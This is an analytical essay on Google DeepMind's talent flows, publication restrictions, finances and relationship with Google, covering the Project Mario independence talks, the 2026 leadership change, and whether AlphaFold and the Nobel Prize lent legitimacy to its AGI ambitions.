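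Google's money must have narrowed the pay gap after 2014, but by 2023 the gap had widened again for some researchers. An investor close to DeepMind told Smith that recruiters were calling its researchers and promising salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. A researcher who refused such an offer presumably had a strong reason to stay, but it could have been Google's computers or a family settled in London as easily as the right to publish.

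The combination of money and freedom to publish probably drew researchers to DeepMind. For a few years, hardly any other employer in Europe offered university scientists both. The evidence does not show how many would have come for the salary alone.

### How the company tightened its rules

DeepMind's managers restricted publishing, but not on a single date. This makes it harder to judge how much researchers valued publishing from how they responded to the restrictions.

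In 2019 some researchers were already complaining to Hodson that they had to battle through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a conference or journal. He warned that too much secrecy could sour the academic atmosphere and weaken employees' loyalty. Yet he counted only three AI engineers who had left since the start of that year, plus a prominent security engineer who had returned to Google. Annoyance over approvals evidently did not drive many people out while DeepMind was still publishing heavily. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha that Smith reported.

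ChatGPT changed the incentives to publish. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run his department much like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. His instruction applied to Google's own researchers, whom the company merged two months later with DeepMind, which also had a tradition of publishing.

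In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind now held some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months and required several approvals before publication. Three former scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or show Gemini in a poor light, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The company had also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so protecting Gemini's reputation can't have been the only motive.

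DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. *Shifting Tides*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, summarised the company's practical defence, which was that clearer rules would save researchers from spending months on papers that managers would later block, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The defence has some force. A six-month delay is a nuisance for most scientists and a serious problem mainly for those in fast-moving fields, such as generative AI, where a rival may publish the same idea first.

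According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the rules were a direct reason for some researchers to leave. The strongest account from a named researcher comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail. Carlini (2025) announced his move to Anthropic in *Career Update*, a month before the Financial Times published its story. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should contain no public relations or legal hedging. He thought DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs.

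Carlini's testimony is strong evidence of why someone left but weak evidence of why people joined DeepMind, because the "dream job" he accepted in 2018 was at Google Brain. He was still willing to work for a fairly secretive company, as long as it let him publish on his own subject. He chose Anthropic, which he described as publishing safety research but keeping its work on training models and designing products private. He had considered a university post but preferred a company that trains large models, where he expected to have more influence. He acknowledged that he had received assurances other recruits might not get.

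### Counting arrivals and departures

Nolan obtained the only broad figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In August 2026, Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. It may have missed people without public profiles.

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. No other major AI laboratory lost as much of its share in any region. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired three people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

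These are large changes, but they exaggerate DeepMind's decline in different ways. A company's share of hiring falls when its rivals hire more, even if nobody turns it down. If DeepMind had hired the same number of people in both periods, a roughly fourfold increase in its rivals' hiring would explain the whole fall from 49% to 18.6%. Zeki estimates that the research and engineering workforce has been growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both from small bases. DeepMind's has been growing by 27%, which would be fast in most industries.

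The ratio of arrivals to departures also has a suspicious starting point, the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged Brain into DeepMind. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as arrivals when they changed their employer's name on their public profiles, the figure of twelve is too high. DeepMind's real ratio has probably fallen, given how many people have left since, but perhaps from a lower figure.

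DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in large language models and related systems than it started with. Nolan reported a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners over the previous twelve months. But about two people joined for every one who left, so DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. It was still losing them faster than other kinds of staff, relative to how many it hired, which is a bad sign for a company trying to catch up in language models.

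Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people it counted as authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind. That averages about 11% of the remaining group each year over the five years since publication, which would be hard to call an exodus on the numbers alone.

Several of the people who made DeepMind famous have left, so it can no longer offer recruits the chance to work beside them. Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026, and Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, soon followed. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1bn in its first funding round and is now worth $5.1bn. Ioannis Antonoglou, another member of the AlphaGo team, left in 2024 to start Reflection AI with Misha Laskin.

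Two of the departures that attracted most attention have little to do with the recruiting claim, because neither man had come to Google for DeepMind's fame. Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI two days before Jumper announced his move, had returned to Google in a deal worth more than $2bn, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Dean had spent 27 years at Google. He left in August with several colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop, but the departure was friendlier than it looked, since Google will invest in the company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

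Hassabis dismissed the idea that Google was losing its grip on talent. He told Semafor in June 2026, after the loss of Shazeer and Jumper had helped send Google's shares down by as much as 7%, that it had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory. The size of that bench is a good reason not to worry about a handful of departures, but the best people may still be harder to keep. Semafor gave a better reason for calm in its commentary, arguing that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from young researchers whom companies are now courting at universities than from people who made their discoveries years ago. Zeki's published figures don't separate new graduates from everyone else, so they can't show whether DeepMind still attracts them.

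### Why the figures cannot isolate publishing

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the deterioration coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. This is possible, but Zeki's data are weak evidence that the two coincided. Its comparisons begin in 2022 and 2023, two or three years before the Financial Times reported the embargo. A quarterly series might show departures jumping when managers introduced particular restrictions, but Zeki has only two endpoints three years apart, which can't show this.

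Zeki's interpretations deserve less trust than its counts. In April 2025, the month of the Financial Times story, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that "Google's talent concentration will set the stage of LLM [large language model] dominance". Gemini 3 led its rivals late that year, which seemed to support the prediction, but by the following August Zeki was explaining why Google had lost its advantage.

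A record of departures doesn't show whether researchers left because of publishing rules or pay. In the worked example, the researcher earns £200,000 and values publishing at £70,000, and the closed laboratory offers her £250,000. She will leave if new rules reduce the value she places on publishing to £40,000. She will also leave if the rules stay the same and the offer rises to £280,000. Zeki would record the same departure in both cases, and between 2023 and 2026 DeepMind's rules became stricter while its rivals' offers rose.

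Employees who spoke to Nolan about the departures mostly stressed the offers from rivals. Cash-rich competitors were poaching aggressively, and some engineers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff, having raised pay earlier when Meta was bidding for its researchers. Employees were also frustrated that Google had fallen behind, and one described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Some objected to a contract with the Pentagon. Axios's list of what top researchers consider when they choose an employer included money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly, but not freedom to publish.

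The destinations of people who left DeepMind also suggest that most were not looking for the old academic freedom, since more might then have gone back to universities. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. But publishing could have mattered even to people who moved to a secretive rival. While DeepMind was more open than the alternatives, that openness was a reason to refuse a higher salary elsewhere. Once DeepMind became similarly closed, that reason disappeared. A researcher who then accepted a higher salary would truthfully say that they left for the money, even though the loss of openness had contributed to the decision.

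The most promising comparison is between fields inside DeepMind. The embargo applied to generative AI. Zeki found the company losing ground in language models and computer vision but gaining in robotics and machine learning for science, where the embargo presumably affected fewer papers. The rules may have driven people away, but the same pattern would appear if they made no difference, because rivals were bidding hardest for people who could build language models. Separating the two explanations would require a group of researchers whom rivals wanted just as badly but whose papers DeepMind didn't restrict, or a group whose papers it restricted but whom rivals wanted less. Carlini comes close, since he cared about security papers and left when they became hard to publish, but he was unusually independent, and his case can't be generalized to thousands of researchers.

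Fame also helps researchers leave. The landmark results that may have attracted them in the 2010s made the successful ones more expensive in the 2020s. Semafor noted that investors routinely fund start-ups on the strength of a researcher's record at DeepMind or Brain. Years earlier, Sauermann and Roach had observed that scientists who accept lower pay to publish, because it builds their reputation, may later demand more money or go elsewhere. Silver could raise $1.1bn partly because DeepMind had publicised his work on AlphaGo worldwide.

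Google's position in the AI race has changed again since these figures appeared. In August 2026 its best released model trailed those of several rivals, and Nolan reported that its next major one, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had repeatedly missed deadlines. Google has since released Gemini 4, which puts it back among the three companies with the strongest public models, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. If people were leaving mainly because Google had fallen behind, departures should slow over the coming year even if the publication rules stay the same. If departures continue at the same rate, that explanation becomes weaker, though rivals' shares and salaries would remain a strong one.

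Some former staff think DeepMind was right to give up the old arrangement. Jayakumar told Smith that when the company turned towards products in 2023, morale fell among people doing more fundamental research, because the work DeepMind had hired them to do was no longer the priority. He still approved of the change, and said he would have been more worried if DeepMind had still been putting most of its effort into "very open blue sky research". One former research scientist had left because he doubted that his project would survive. But Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, said he had left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough", and another founder wanted to release products faster than a large listed company would allow.

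## Whether fame won money and independence inside Google

Google had owned DeepMind outright since 2014, so DeepMind could not leave the way an unhappy researcher could. Its budget and independence depended on a few executives in California. Hodson argued that a steady supply of good publicity gave DeepMind leverage over them.

He had DeepMind's losses in mind. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, was watching unprofitable subsidiaries closely. Google Fiber, which was building an internet service, had paused once it became clear that the investment would take decades to pay off, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too. DeepMind had no profits, but it could give Alphabet good news when Google was being accused of invading users' privacy and spreading fake news. Hodson's examples were software that spotted signs of eye disease in scans,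 a program that taught itself chess in nine hours, and the first AlphaFold.

If publicity from its successes gave DeepMind leverage, the company should have done best in its dealings with Google soon after a major success. The obvious dates to check are 2016, when AlphaGo won in Seoul; late 2020, when AlphaFold 2 won at CASP; and October 2024, when the work on AlphaFold 2 was recognised with a Nobel Prize.

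### Losses, a waived loan and a profit

Hodson reported that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54m in 2017 and lost £282m. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, which drew on the following year's accounts, put the 2017 loss at £302.2m. In 2018 the loss grew to £470.2m as staff costs nearly doubled to £398m. City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reported that DeepMind had £1.04bn of debt falling due, £883m of it owed to Alphabet.

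In 2019 Google waived a £1.1bn loan to DeepMind, as Thomson reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). That covered most of the roughly £1.25bn DeepMind had lost from the start of 2017 to the end of 2019, including £476.6m in 2019 alone. The waiver was less generous than it sounds, because DeepMind had already spent the money and Google could only have recovered it from a subsidiary it was itself funding.

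DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8m, in 2020 (ITPro, *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*), almost entirely because Alphabet paid it more. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) reported that DeepMind's revenue more than tripled, from £265m to £826m, while its expenses rose only from £717m to £780m. All its revenue came from research and development services to other parts of Alphabet, and DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump. On 2019's revenue, it would have lost more than £500m in 2020. Because the profit depended on an internal price, it is poor evidence that DeepMind's work had suddenly become more valuable.

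Later figures come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, and the following year's filing.

| Year | Revenue from Alphabet companies (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

Costs are a better guide to Google's generosity than profits. DeepMind's staff bill doubled within two years of AlphaGo's victory, and its total costs rose from £780m in 2020 to £1,010m in 2022, after AlphaFold 2. Both increases fit Hodson's argument. But costs rose by another £381m in 2023, mainly because of staff, as Google put DeepMind to work on Gemini. Google evidently had commercial reasons to spend heavily on AI researchers, which grew stronger throughout the period.

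DeepMind may not have needed much leverage to get the money. Alphabet made about $31bn in profit in 2018, more than fifty times DeepMind's loss that year. Hodson himself called the 2017 loss a pittance for such a rich company. Google Fiber is also a doubtful comparison, since Alphabet expected Fiber to become a business of its own. Hassabis said in 2023 that this had never been "the goal or the remit" for DeepMind (Patel, in *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, an interview for the technology site The Verge).

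### The 40% saving

Google might also have paid for DeepMind because its technology was useful. The best-known example is a system for running the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Hodson wrote that DeepMind claimed in 2016 to have cut Google's energy bill by 40%. But in its announcement that July, the company claimed only that the system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, and the total overhead, meaning all the electricity a data centre uses beyond what its computers draw, by 15%.

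A reader who remembered only "40%" would have overestimated the saving in total electricity use about 25-fold. Google's overhead at the time averaged roughly 12 units of electricity for every 100 used by the computers in its data centres. Cutting that overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6%. For a company with an estimated 2.5m servers, that is still a lot of electricity.

Some insiders told Hodson that even DeepMind's real contribution was overblown, because Google had been using algorithms to optimise its data centres long before DeepMind existed. The Google employee who told him that DeepMind just wanted PR was talking about this project, and may have resented a famous laboratory taking credit for work Google's own engineers had done for years. Still, the remark is the most direct testimony that anyone at Google saw DeepMind's publicity as aimed at Alphabet.

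The employee, though, was describing an attempt to look useful, while Hodson's broader argument is that DeepMind could benefit from being admired. Commenting on DeepMind's 2018 loss, its spokesperson also emphasised usefulness, pointing to the progress of the "DeepMind for Google" team, according to City A.M. Hassabis likewise told Patel that DeepMind's applied team had quietly made hundreds of launches with Google's product groups. The company gave outsiders no way to value these launches, so they cannot tell how much of the £826m that Alphabet paid DeepMind in 2020 it would have paid to an obscure contractor.

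### What the founders won in 2014

DeepMind obtained its strongest known protection before the public had heard of the company. In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a person familiar with the deal. Hodson, who revealed the agreement's existence, reported that senior barristers in London had drawn it up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created any. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The deal also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

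DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so what is known of its terms comes mainly from one anonymous source, who thought it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". Hassabis has confirmed a different part of the bargain, telling Patel that when Google bought DeepMind, the two sides agreed that DeepMind would research general AI. He said its remit also included using AI to speed up science.

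The founders won all this with a talented team, the Atari program and the option of saying no. They had plenty of cash, according to Hodson, and had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Fame had very little to do with it, since the sale came a year before the Atari work appeared in *Nature* and two years before AlphaGo's match.

The closest comparison is Google Brain, an equally distinguished laboratory inside the same company. Brain worked more closely with Google's products. While planning the 2023 merger, managers listed the ten greatest breakthroughs from each group, and Hassabis estimated that the combined list covered 80–90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. DeepMind had a separate company, a research remit and far more headlines. It already had the company and the remit when it joined Google, so the difference between the two laboratories owes more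 to how each began than to AlphaGo.

### Project Mario

The agreement did not settle who would control DeepMind in the long run. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of Project Mario, the talks in which the founders tried to settle it. The talks began in 2015, the year Google reorganised itself as Alphabet, with an offer of greater independence for DeepMind.

One proposal was for a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. A majority required five votes, so either side would have needed to persuade at least two of the outsiders. Google could have kept a large financial interest in DeepMind while losing the power to decide alone what to do with AGI. By 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, the talks had produced a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the binding contract is written.

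In case they failed, DeepMind's leaders also planned to leave Google with $5bn of backing, of which Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1bn. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of spending, $5bn would have lasted between five and six years, and Hoffman's pledge about one. The plan was serious, but most of the money still had to come from other backers. Google would also have kept DeepMind's code and patents, and the founders would have lost access to Google's computers, which had been one of their main reasons for selling. They could have taken only the colleagues who were willing to follow them.

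Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, resisted a separation because he valued DeepMind's scientists highly and did not want to deplete Google's scientific staff.

Terms discussed in 2018 included $15bn over ten years. At $1.5bn a year, this was more than two and a half times DeepMind's loss in 2018, so the founders were asking Google for ample funding as well as independence. But Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks, less than six months after AlphaFold 2 had brought DeepMind some of the best publicity in its history.

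Google eventually gave DeepMind a budget on the scale it had sought, but none of the control. In 2023 Alphabet companies paid DeepMind £1,527m (about $1.9bn), more than the annual average under the 2018 terms. The comparison is imperfect because by then DeepMind was building a commercial product and researchers' pay had risen.

Mallaby's account relies heavily on Hassabis and others on DeepMind's side of the talks, who may overstate how close they came to leaving. But they also describe years of talks that ended in defeat, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted to exaggerate the power of their reputation.

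### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple bargaining model helps explain how fame could bring DeepMind more money and still leave it less likely to win its freedom. Suppose DeepMind and Google can create a value V together. If they split up, DeepMind gets a fallback worth d and Google gets one worth g. Staying together therefore creates a surplus of V − d − g. If they bargain equally well, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so DeepMind receives:

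d + ½(V − d − g)

If V = 20, g = 10 and d = 2, the surplus is 8 and DeepMind gets 2 + 4 = 6. If fame then brings offers from outside investors and raises DeepMind's fallback, d, to 5, the surplus shrinks to 5 and DeepMind gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. DeepMind gains without leaving, because Google pays more to keep it.

But fame may also make DeepMind more valuable to Google. The last row of the table shows the case where the joint value rises to 30 as well.

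| Invented case | Joint value | DeepMind's fallback | DeepMind gets | Google gets | Google's loss if they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known laboratory | 20 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Better outside offers | 20 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Better offers and more value to Google | 30 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Google's fallback is 10 in every case. In the last case, DeepMind gets more than twice what it got as a little-known laboratory, but Google would lose nearly twice as much from a split.

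Outside offers alone reduce Google's loss from a split, as the middle row shows, because Google is already paying so much to prevent one. Fame makes DeepMind harder to release only if it raises the joint value by more than it raises DeepMind's fallback. It probably did by 2018. A laboratory that could win scientific prizes and supply AI was worth a great deal to Google, which owned the world's largest search engine, while the founders' best alternative was a fund they had not finished raising.

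The model leaves out the founders' wish for independence for its own sake. They could in principle have accepted less money in return for more control, but Google had plenty of money. A breakdown in talks also counts as a split in the model, but Google would still have owned DeepMind. The strength of the threat to leave depended on how many researchers would have resigned, which nobody knew. Google's ownership therefore made DeepMind's position weaker than it appears from these numbers.

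### Larry Page and the fear of rivals

Olson attributed DeepMind's early freedom to the support of Larry Page, who ran Alphabet until December 2019. Hodson helped explain that support by reporting that Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s and that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Page therefore did not need a Go match to persuade him that AGI was worth pursuing, although the match may have confirmed that he had backed the right people.

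Page's departure provides a rough test of whether DeepMind's autonomy depended on its reputation. After he left, AlphaFold 2 raised that reputation, but DeepMind's hopes of independence ended within eighteen months. If reputation had been the main source of its autonomy, its prospects of independence should have improved. AI was also becoming more valuable commercially, which would have made any chief executive less willing to give up control. Either Page's departure or AI's growing commercial value could explain the outcome without fame having had much effect.

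Google's fear of losing staff is harder to separate from DeepMind's fame. Rivals were already trying to hire DeepMind's researchers before AlphaGo, and after AlphaGo and AlphaFold, other companies and investors wanted them even more. These results probably gave DeepMind more leverage by making the loss of its researchers more damaging to Google. They also gave Pichai a better reason to keep those researchers.

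Fame probably helped DeepMind in a more limited way, by making its spending easier to defend to a finance chief. For most of a decade Google paid for work on Go, proteins and other problems that brought in little money. Hassabis told Patel that Google understood "blue sky" research, and he cited AlphaGo, AlphaFold and more than 20 papers in *Nature* and *Science* as what it had got in return. But no one who made a budget decision at Google has said publicly that a landmark result changed it. It is reasonable to think that fame helped DeepMind get money, though the evidence is circumstantial. The case that it also helped DeepMind gain control is weak, because DeepMind got its best terms before it was famous and the talks failed at the height of its fame.

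### From separate company to Google's engine room

DeepMind lost some of its independence while its reputation was still growing. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health, its division for building hospital software, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said everyone had agreed it made sense to combine the work. This was the same year as the $15bn terms and a few weeks before the first AlphaFold's victory. Hodson concluded that the outlying parts of DeepMind were vulnerable to Google, and wondered whether its work on AGI would be next.

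In April 2023, the merger with Google Brain ended DeepMind's separate position within Alphabet and brought it into Google itself. Patel, a journalist, suggested to Hassabis that ChatGPT had prompted the merger. Hassabis replied that the effect was indirect. He said the public's reaction had confirmed that AI was entering a new era, which called for more focus on products and more pooling of computing power. He also said the merger had come out of "a conversation" among senior leaders, not an order from Pichai. Hassabis was unlikely to tell a journalist that his boss had forced the merger on him, but his account is plausible because he had something to gain from it.

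Hassabis now ran both laboratories. His record of famous results may have helped him get the job ahead of Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, though there is no testimony that it did. In exchange he accepted narrower freedom. DeepMind had won a remit in 2014 to pursue research into general AI, but in 2023 he said it would "retain some latitude" in choosing the processes and systems it used to build the most capable AI.

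The accounts of the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, also suggest how closely Google had absorbed it. In the filing for 2023, the directors wrote that combining the teams had "no impact on the operations of the company". The company's workforce was on the payroll of other Alphabet firms, and neither of its two directors was a founder. It relied on Google's written assurance of enough financial support for at least another year. Large groups often run subsidiaries like this, and Hassabis could lead the laboratory without sitting on the company's board. But the original company had little left that could be separated from Google.

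Olson expected the Nobel Prize to increase Hassabis's credibility at Alphabet. It may have, but other people still acquired parts of his authority. In June 2025, eight months after the award, Pichai gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new post of chief AI architect for Google. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would move from London to California and answer directly to Pichai in that role, while still answering to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief. This arrangement is consistent with what one DeepMind engineer later told Nolan, that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

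The bigger change came in August 2026, when Hassabis became chairman and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. In memos published with Hassabis as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). DeepMind, which had kept its own chief executive through the sale and the merger, no longer had one.

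Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. He wrote that he wanted "time and space" to think about AGI and would also spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. He proudly told staff that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google". That was a great commercial success for a laboratory that once lost £477m in a year, but it is hard to imagine the founders choosing that description while they were negotiating Project Mario.

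The change may have less flattering explanations. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several prominent researchers had recently left. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganisation. These pressures could have cost any technology chief executive his job, however many prizes he had won. If they explain the change, Hassabis's scientific standing did not protect him when a product fell behind, although it may have helped him get a dignified new role.

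Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View, Google's headquarters in California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the reshuffle a small step in a gradual trend. Constantin (2026) took a similar view in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. By the end of November, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Business Standard, 2026) treated Kavukcuoglu as the head of DeepMind, whatever his formal title.

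Google denies that power is moving to California. A spokesperson told Nolan that Google remained committed to DeepMind's presence in London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The commitment to London is credible, and Hassabis's memo mentions a new office there. But the denial is compatible with most of what the engineers said. DeepMind can keep thousands of people in London while the person who runs it works in Mountain View and answers to Pichai. The promise of research autonomy is more important and harder to check. Unlike the terms the founders won in 2014, it is not known to be backed by a contract.

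## Whether landmark results made the AGI programme look benign

DeepMind's reputation had to impress only a few executives within Google, but it could also influence voters, scientists and ministers outside the company. One version of the legitimacy claim is that the science shielded the AGI programme from criticism.

"Cover" could mean concealment, where people admire the science and never learn that DeepMind is trying to build AGI. It could mean deflection, where people know about AGI, or about Google's market power, but their attention is on the protein research. Or it could mean justification, where people think about AGI and approve of it because they expect it to produce more results like AlphaFold. DeepMind's public statements are enough to test for concealment, but testing for deflection or justification requires evidence of how an audience reacts.

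### An aim announced in public

The record suggests that DeepMind did not conceal its aim of building AGI. According to Hodson, the company's name first appeared in public in 2010, on the opening slide of Hassabis's Singularity Summit talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hassabis presented the same plan to venture capitalists that year. McDowell (2026) reports that he recalled at Stanford's business school that the investors were "quite confused", but that he and his colleagues "really meant it". He later told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change and financial systems, among other subjects.

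Hassabis is no quieter about AGI now. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on a statement he made in 2026, reports that he placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity. He also asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee companies that build the most advanced models, similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. That request suggests he was not trying to hide what his company was building.

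DeepMind's secrecy about AGI would have worked just as well without AlphaGo, because it relied on a confidential contract and an approval process. The contract, the founders' agreement with Google on who would control AGI, stayed private until 2019. Managers also vetted papers, partly for fear of scaring the public.

AlphaGo may even have drawn attention to the prospect of powerful AI. Hodson recalled that people worried about the potential menace of computers after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's own staff prepared for similar questions before the match in Seoul. Beating a human champion on live television was unlikely to stop people thinking about machines that outperform humans. AlphaFold fits the critics' argument much better, because it didn't defeat a well-known opponent and its obvious use is in medicine.

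### The glow of a Nobel

Olson made the case for deflection in a column in The Star in October 2024, a few days after Hassabis won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google executive, shared the physics prize. She predicted that the prizes would support the argument Google's lawyers were already making that its services were good for society, and might win the company some goodwill from the public and regulators.

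She then listed what she thought the acclaim might hide. Google earned nearly 80% of its revenue from advertising and was putting adverts into its new AI search tool. It had fired two AI ethics researchers who had warned that its models could entrench bias, spread misinformation and use too much energy. DeepMind had become more focused on products, and information about its health and climate work had disappeared from its homepage. She thought the public was applauding DeepMind as it had been before these changes.

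Olson also doubted that the prize was due. She compared it to the peace prize that Barack Obama received a year after his election, and wrote that AlphaFold's broad effect on medicine and drug discovery was still unclear. This matters to her argument about Google, because the company would have deserved some of the prestige it gained if the prize had rewarded proven medical benefits. Still, she hoped the prize would persuade rich technology companies to spend much more on projects like protein folding.

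Her description of the tension between Google's image and its business is convincing, but she supported her forecast about the audience with no survey of the public and no example of a regulator who had softened. In April 2025, six months after the prizes, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. The ruling is only weak evidence against her forecast, since judges are supposed to ignore a defendant's prizes.

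Hinton's prize is a bigger problem for the forecast, because scientific prestige belongs partly to the scientists, who can use it against the company where they earned it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts that Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could warn about AI's dangers without considering the company's interests. In 2025 he criticised Google for changing its position on military AI. One of the two Nobels that Olson counted in Google's favour therefore made one of its best-known critics more famous.

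An experiment could test both deflection and justification. Researchers would randomly assign participants to see an account of AlphaFold that credits DeepMind, the same account crediting a university, or something unrelated. They would then ask all participants whether DeepMind should be free to build AGI, how worried they were about it, and what they thought of Google's market power.

If the first group became more favourable to DeepMind's AGI programme and the second did not, the credit for AlphaFold would have carried over to the company. If both became more favourable by the same amount, people would be warming to AI in general. The experiment would need separate questions about approval and worry, because reading about AlphaFold might make someone trust DeepMind more and also find AI more alarming. It would measure only the effect of reading one article, though, and DeepMind has been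 in the news for a decade.

### AlphaFold as an argument for AGI

Hassabis himself openly uses science to justify the AGI programme. At Stanford he described a mission to create "the ultimate tool for science". McDowell presented this mission as building on Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away. In a February interview with Fortune (2026), Hassabis predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 or 15 years. He said AI would personalise medicine, cure major diseases and find materials for fusion or better solar power, and that humanity would eventually travel to the stars.

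Hassabis does not use these benefits to deny the dangers. Asked for the worst case in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he named both the misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states and the risk from AGI itself. He mentioned medicine when discussing misuse, where the problem was how to let good people "cure terrible diseases" with a technology while keeping it from bad ones. His answer is candid, but he assumes that someone will build the technology and that the remaining problem is to manage it, and he does not address whether anyone should build AGI at all.

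Critics can fairly object that AlphaFold's success doesn't by itself justify building AGI. AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and can't make plans, write code or deceive anyone, while the dangers Hassabis describes come from systems that can do many things, increasingly without supervision. Someone could accept that AlphaFold shows a narrow system can help science and conclude that the world should build more narrow systems and leave AGI alone.

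Hassabis can reasonably reply that AlphaFold took a specialist team years on a single problem, while a general system might help with thousands. DeepMind's newer scientific tools make this reply stronger than it was in 2020. AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms, runs on Gemini, and the company's "AI co-scientist" is a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. If such tools become as useful to science as AlphaFold, they will be much better evidence than AlphaFold for the benefits of general AI. They will be little help in judging whether those benefits outweigh the risks, which AlphaFold cannot settle either.

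Some of the trust may rest on Hassabis more than on any of DeepMind's systems. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described him as a Nobel laureate whom many people considered a good steward for Google's ambitions as AI grew more powerful. This is the closest thing to testimony for the legitimacy claim, but Axios did not say who these people were or whether the Nobel had changed their minds.

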